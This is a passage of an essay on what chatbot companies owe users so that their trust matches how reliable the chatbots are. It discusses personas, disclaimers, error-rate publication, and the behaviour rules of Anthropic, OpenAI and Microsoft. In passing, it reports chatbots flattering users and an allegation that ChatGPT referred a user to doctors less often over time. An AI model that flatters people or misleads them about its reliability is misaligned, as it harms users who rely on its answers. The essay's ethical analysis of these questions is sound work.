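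### What a friendly manner promises

There is good evidence, including the travel-bot experiments, that the descriptions and titles companies give their chatbots lead users to expect reliable answers. The evidence is much weaker for human-like features such as a first name. A company can also say that it made its chatbot friendly to help people use it, not to vouch for its answers.

Bhat and Long (2025) are suspicious of this defence. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, they argue that a chatbot spreads "affective misinformation" when it seems to understand people's feelings without making clear that it has no feelings itself. In early 2025 one of them held ten test conversations with each of six chatbots. When a user said they were lonely, Claude replied, "I'm here for you". The audit did not measure what users came to believe, so it cannot show that anyone was misled.

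Bhat and Long accept that emotionally fluent replies can help people who are lonely, anxious or find communication hard. The health workers in Rajasthan, for example, felt freer to ask a friendly bot questions. Companies can keep this benefit under a duty about expectations, which forbids friendliness that includes a false claim. A chatbot can answer a question about menstruation kindly without attributing the answer to an invented colleague called Radhika.

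### Better than the alternative

Many users are right to defer. If a chatbot is more accurate than anything else they would consult, a company that encourages them to use it does them a favour, even if some of its answers are wrong. Checking an answer can also be easy, as it is for a registration deadline.

Both points are correct, but care is still needed. A user might have 100 questions, 80 of them everyday ones and 20 about local rules. On the everyday questions, the chatbot might be right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary web search. On local rules, it might be right 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the official website.

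| What the user does | Everyday questions right | Local questions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses the chatbot | 64 | 19 | 83 |
| Defers to it on everything | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Defers to it only on everyday questions | 76 | 19 | 95 |

Deferring to the chatbot on everything is better than never using it, so the defence holds. But the user could gain another seven correct answers by knowing where the chatbot is weak. Looking up 20 answers takes little time, but few people would look up all 100. Checking takes too long mainly because users don't know which answers to check, and the company is in a better position to find out.

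A deeper version of this defence appeals to each user's prospects in advance. Suppose a chatbot cuts every user's chance of a serious medical mistake from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Each user has reason to welcome it beforehand, but among a million users 2,000 will still suffer such a mistake, including some who would have been safe without the chatbot. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether the victims have a complaint. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick argued for judging such a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, which favours the company. Others give more weight to those who actually suffer.

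The argument for care doesn't depend on settling that dispute. If the company could cut the risk to 1 in 1,000 by telling people which questions its chatbot handles badly, every user would have reason, even before knowing whether they would be harmed, to reject a principle that let the company keep quiet.

### Fair notice

A company may reply that it told users about errors and let them choose. Scanlon discusses a similar defence in chapter 6 of the same book. In his example, a city has to move hazardous waste, and officials put up fences and warn people to stay away. Someone who understands the warning and goes in out of curiosity has little complaint against the officials.

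Scanlon's explanation is that the officials had done enough to give people a good opportunity to protect themselves. On this view, a warning is a defence only to the extent that it protects people. The fence and signs mark where the danger is, while "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is more like a sign at the city limits saying that parts of the city may be unsafe.

Experiments have not settled whether such a notice corrects people's expectations. Those on standing disclaimers found no reliable benefit, but several were too small to rule one out. If a good trial showed that a company's notice led users to check the answers most likely to be wrong, this part of the argument would not hold for that company.

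### Who else is to blame

The company that makes a model often does not run the chatbot a customer uses. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a revised internal standard with separate chapters on the responsibilities of developers and deployers. Deployers sometimes know more than the model's maker, as Air Canada did about its own fares, so a duty based on superior knowledge may fall on them instead.

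Dividing responsibility makes sense if each company answers for what it knows and controls. The pharmacy chose to call its chatbot a "personal pharmacist" and should be able to justify that title. It can do that only if the model's maker discloses how often the model is wrong about drug interactions. If the maker withholds those figures, it can't fairly leave the pharmacy solely responsible.

Users can be at fault too, like the lawyers who cited fictitious cases in court filings. But a lawyer's negligence does not make a company less responsible for overselling its product. A user who ignores a specific warning, such as "check this dose with a pharmacist", has a much weaker complaint against the company than one who ignores a general disclaimer in a footer.

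### Whether one company can hold back alone

People are more inclined to return to a chatbot that takes their side, so a company that trains flattery out of its model may lose users to a competitor that doesn't. Scanlon's test takes such burdens into account, so a company could reasonably reject a principle that required it to ruin itself without helping users, who would move to a worse product.

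This defence does not excuse false impressions in advertising. A shopkeeper who uses honest scales may sell less than a cheat across the road, but he has no right to the sales he would gain by cheating. OpenAI chose to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5 at some risk to users' satisfaction, which suggests that companies have some room for restraint.

The defence is much stronger for publishing errors. If one company reports that its chatbot gets 10% of voting questions wrong and a rival with a rate of 30% stays silent, voters may pick the rival. Each company then has a reason to wait for the others. A company acting alone can still support a common test and agree to publish its results. The advertising industry already checks claims through a joint body, so this kind of cooperation is possible.

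### What companies accept in their own rules

Three of the largest developers have written down how their models should behave, and Anthropic accepts the most of the argument. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the character and values the company wants its model to have. It demands honesty because "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us", a line the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The standards he lists include being truthful, non-manipulative and calibrated (sounding only as sure as the evidence warrants).

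Anthropic judges a person's reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, and Claude need not teach them. The company also wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether AI deserves it, which is close to the idea of appropriate reliance.

According to Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Anthropic worries that a rule always to recommend professional help could teach Claude to care more about following procedure than about helping. The experiments lend this view some support, because a warning that never varies carries little information. But without a fixed rule, the decision is left to the model's judgement, and Winters's lawyers allege that ChatGPT referred him to doctors less often the more he used it.

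OpenAI's Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users. A revision in October 2025 also discouraged language that could make people emotionally reliant on the assistant. The 2025 editions ranked possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

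The order is sensible, but a model also needs to know how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 10 points and a hedged one 8, while a hedged wrong answer costs 5 and a confident one 10. Hedging loses 2 points when the model is right and saves 5 when it is wrong. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the model should hedge when

$$2p < 5(1 - p)$$

which means when *p* is below about 71%. If the question concerns a drug dose, so that hedging a wrong answer saves 50 points, the threshold rises to about 96%. The Model Spec accordingly called for more caution when the stakes are high.

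Microsoft's rules are the newest and the least developed. On 14 September 2026 the company opened a six-week consultation on Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers models built in-house. According to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), the draft forbids deception, requires models to make their reasoning visible and puts them firmly under human control. These rules mainly address models that resist people, and users who believe a polite, obedient model when it is wrong need a different kind of protection.

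*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) also points out that the draft covers Microsoft's own models but not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. A customer would have to know which model was behind a Copilot feature to know whether the code applied. The draft makes businesses that build on Microsoft's models responsible for using them appropriately. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and Hennis reports that the company calls it a "north star", not a guarantee.

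The companies disagree most about human-likeness. Anthropic thinks it may be desirable for Claude to embrace some human-like qualities, partly because the model learned from human writing. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, attacked Anthropic's approach two days after his company released its draft. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) insists that AI systems have no feelings and that companies must not train them to act as though they do. But Microsoft welcomed users to "your personal AI companion" in its terms for Copilot.

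Suleyman's main concern is that people could lose control of an AI that believes it has rights. The dispute has limited bearing on deference, because people were more willing to follow ChatGPT's advice when they thought it more intelligent, but not when they thought it more conscious. A persona that exaggerates what a chatbot knows is therefore a more urgent problem than one that hints at feelings.

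All three documents cover how models behave and omit much of what companies owe users under this argument. Even a perfectly honest model doesn't control its maker's advertising, and it can't publish error rates that its maker hasn't measured. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude falls short, for example in its system cards, the long technical reports released with new models. But it wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read. In an article excerpted in University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany argues that if the text is too hard for the public, Anthropic should have produced a version that suits them.

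### Duties that follow

A company could help users most by publishing error rates by subject. It would draw a sample of real questions about, say, drug interactions, have specialists grade the answers, and report how many were wrong and how many could have caused harm. With 1,000 graded answers and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The company would need to repeat the test for each new model and show the result next to answers on that subject, since few users will look for it in a technical report.

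A company should test what beliefs its advertisements create. It could show an advertisement to half of a random sample, then ask everyone in the sample how many of 100 medical answers they expect the chatbot to get right. If viewers say 95, the others say 88 and the true figure is 85, the advertisement has made an existing overestimate worse, and the company should change it. Such a test costs little compared with a national campaign, and due care seems to require at least this much.

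Matching the persona to the product's competence is harder. A reasonable rule would let a company use an expert's title only for work on which it has tested the chatbot against such experts, with ordinary people asking the questions. The claim "expert in anything" would fail on OpenAI's own test of professional work. Hawley's later book, *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), supports this approach. She argues that trustworthy people meet their commitments and avoid making ones they can't meet.

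Bhat and Long would go further and replace names such as Claude with titles such as "Language Model Assistant". The evidence on names gives little reason to expect this to help much. They also suggest a notice that replies are "generated instantly but shown slowly to feel more conversational". Chat apps often display text as the model produces it, piece by piece, so in many products this notice would be false. Companies would do more good by training models not to flatter, because agreement raises trust far more reliably than a name does.

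Companies should also pay for checks that work. Even invented links can raise trust, so a company that displays links has a duty to make sure they support the answer. It should let outside researchers test its checks on whole groups of users, including those who never click, and publish the results even if the feature proves useless.

The goal of preventing losses also suggests a duty to correct serious errors in answers already given, much as a carmaker recalls faulty cars it has already sold. If a company discovers that its model told people for three months that two medicines were safe together when they are not, correcting the model protects future users but not those who have already asked. Where users have accounts and saved conversations, the company could search for the affected answers and send a correction. Because the search would intrude on private health conversations, the company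 should limit it to serious errors, automate it and let people opt out.
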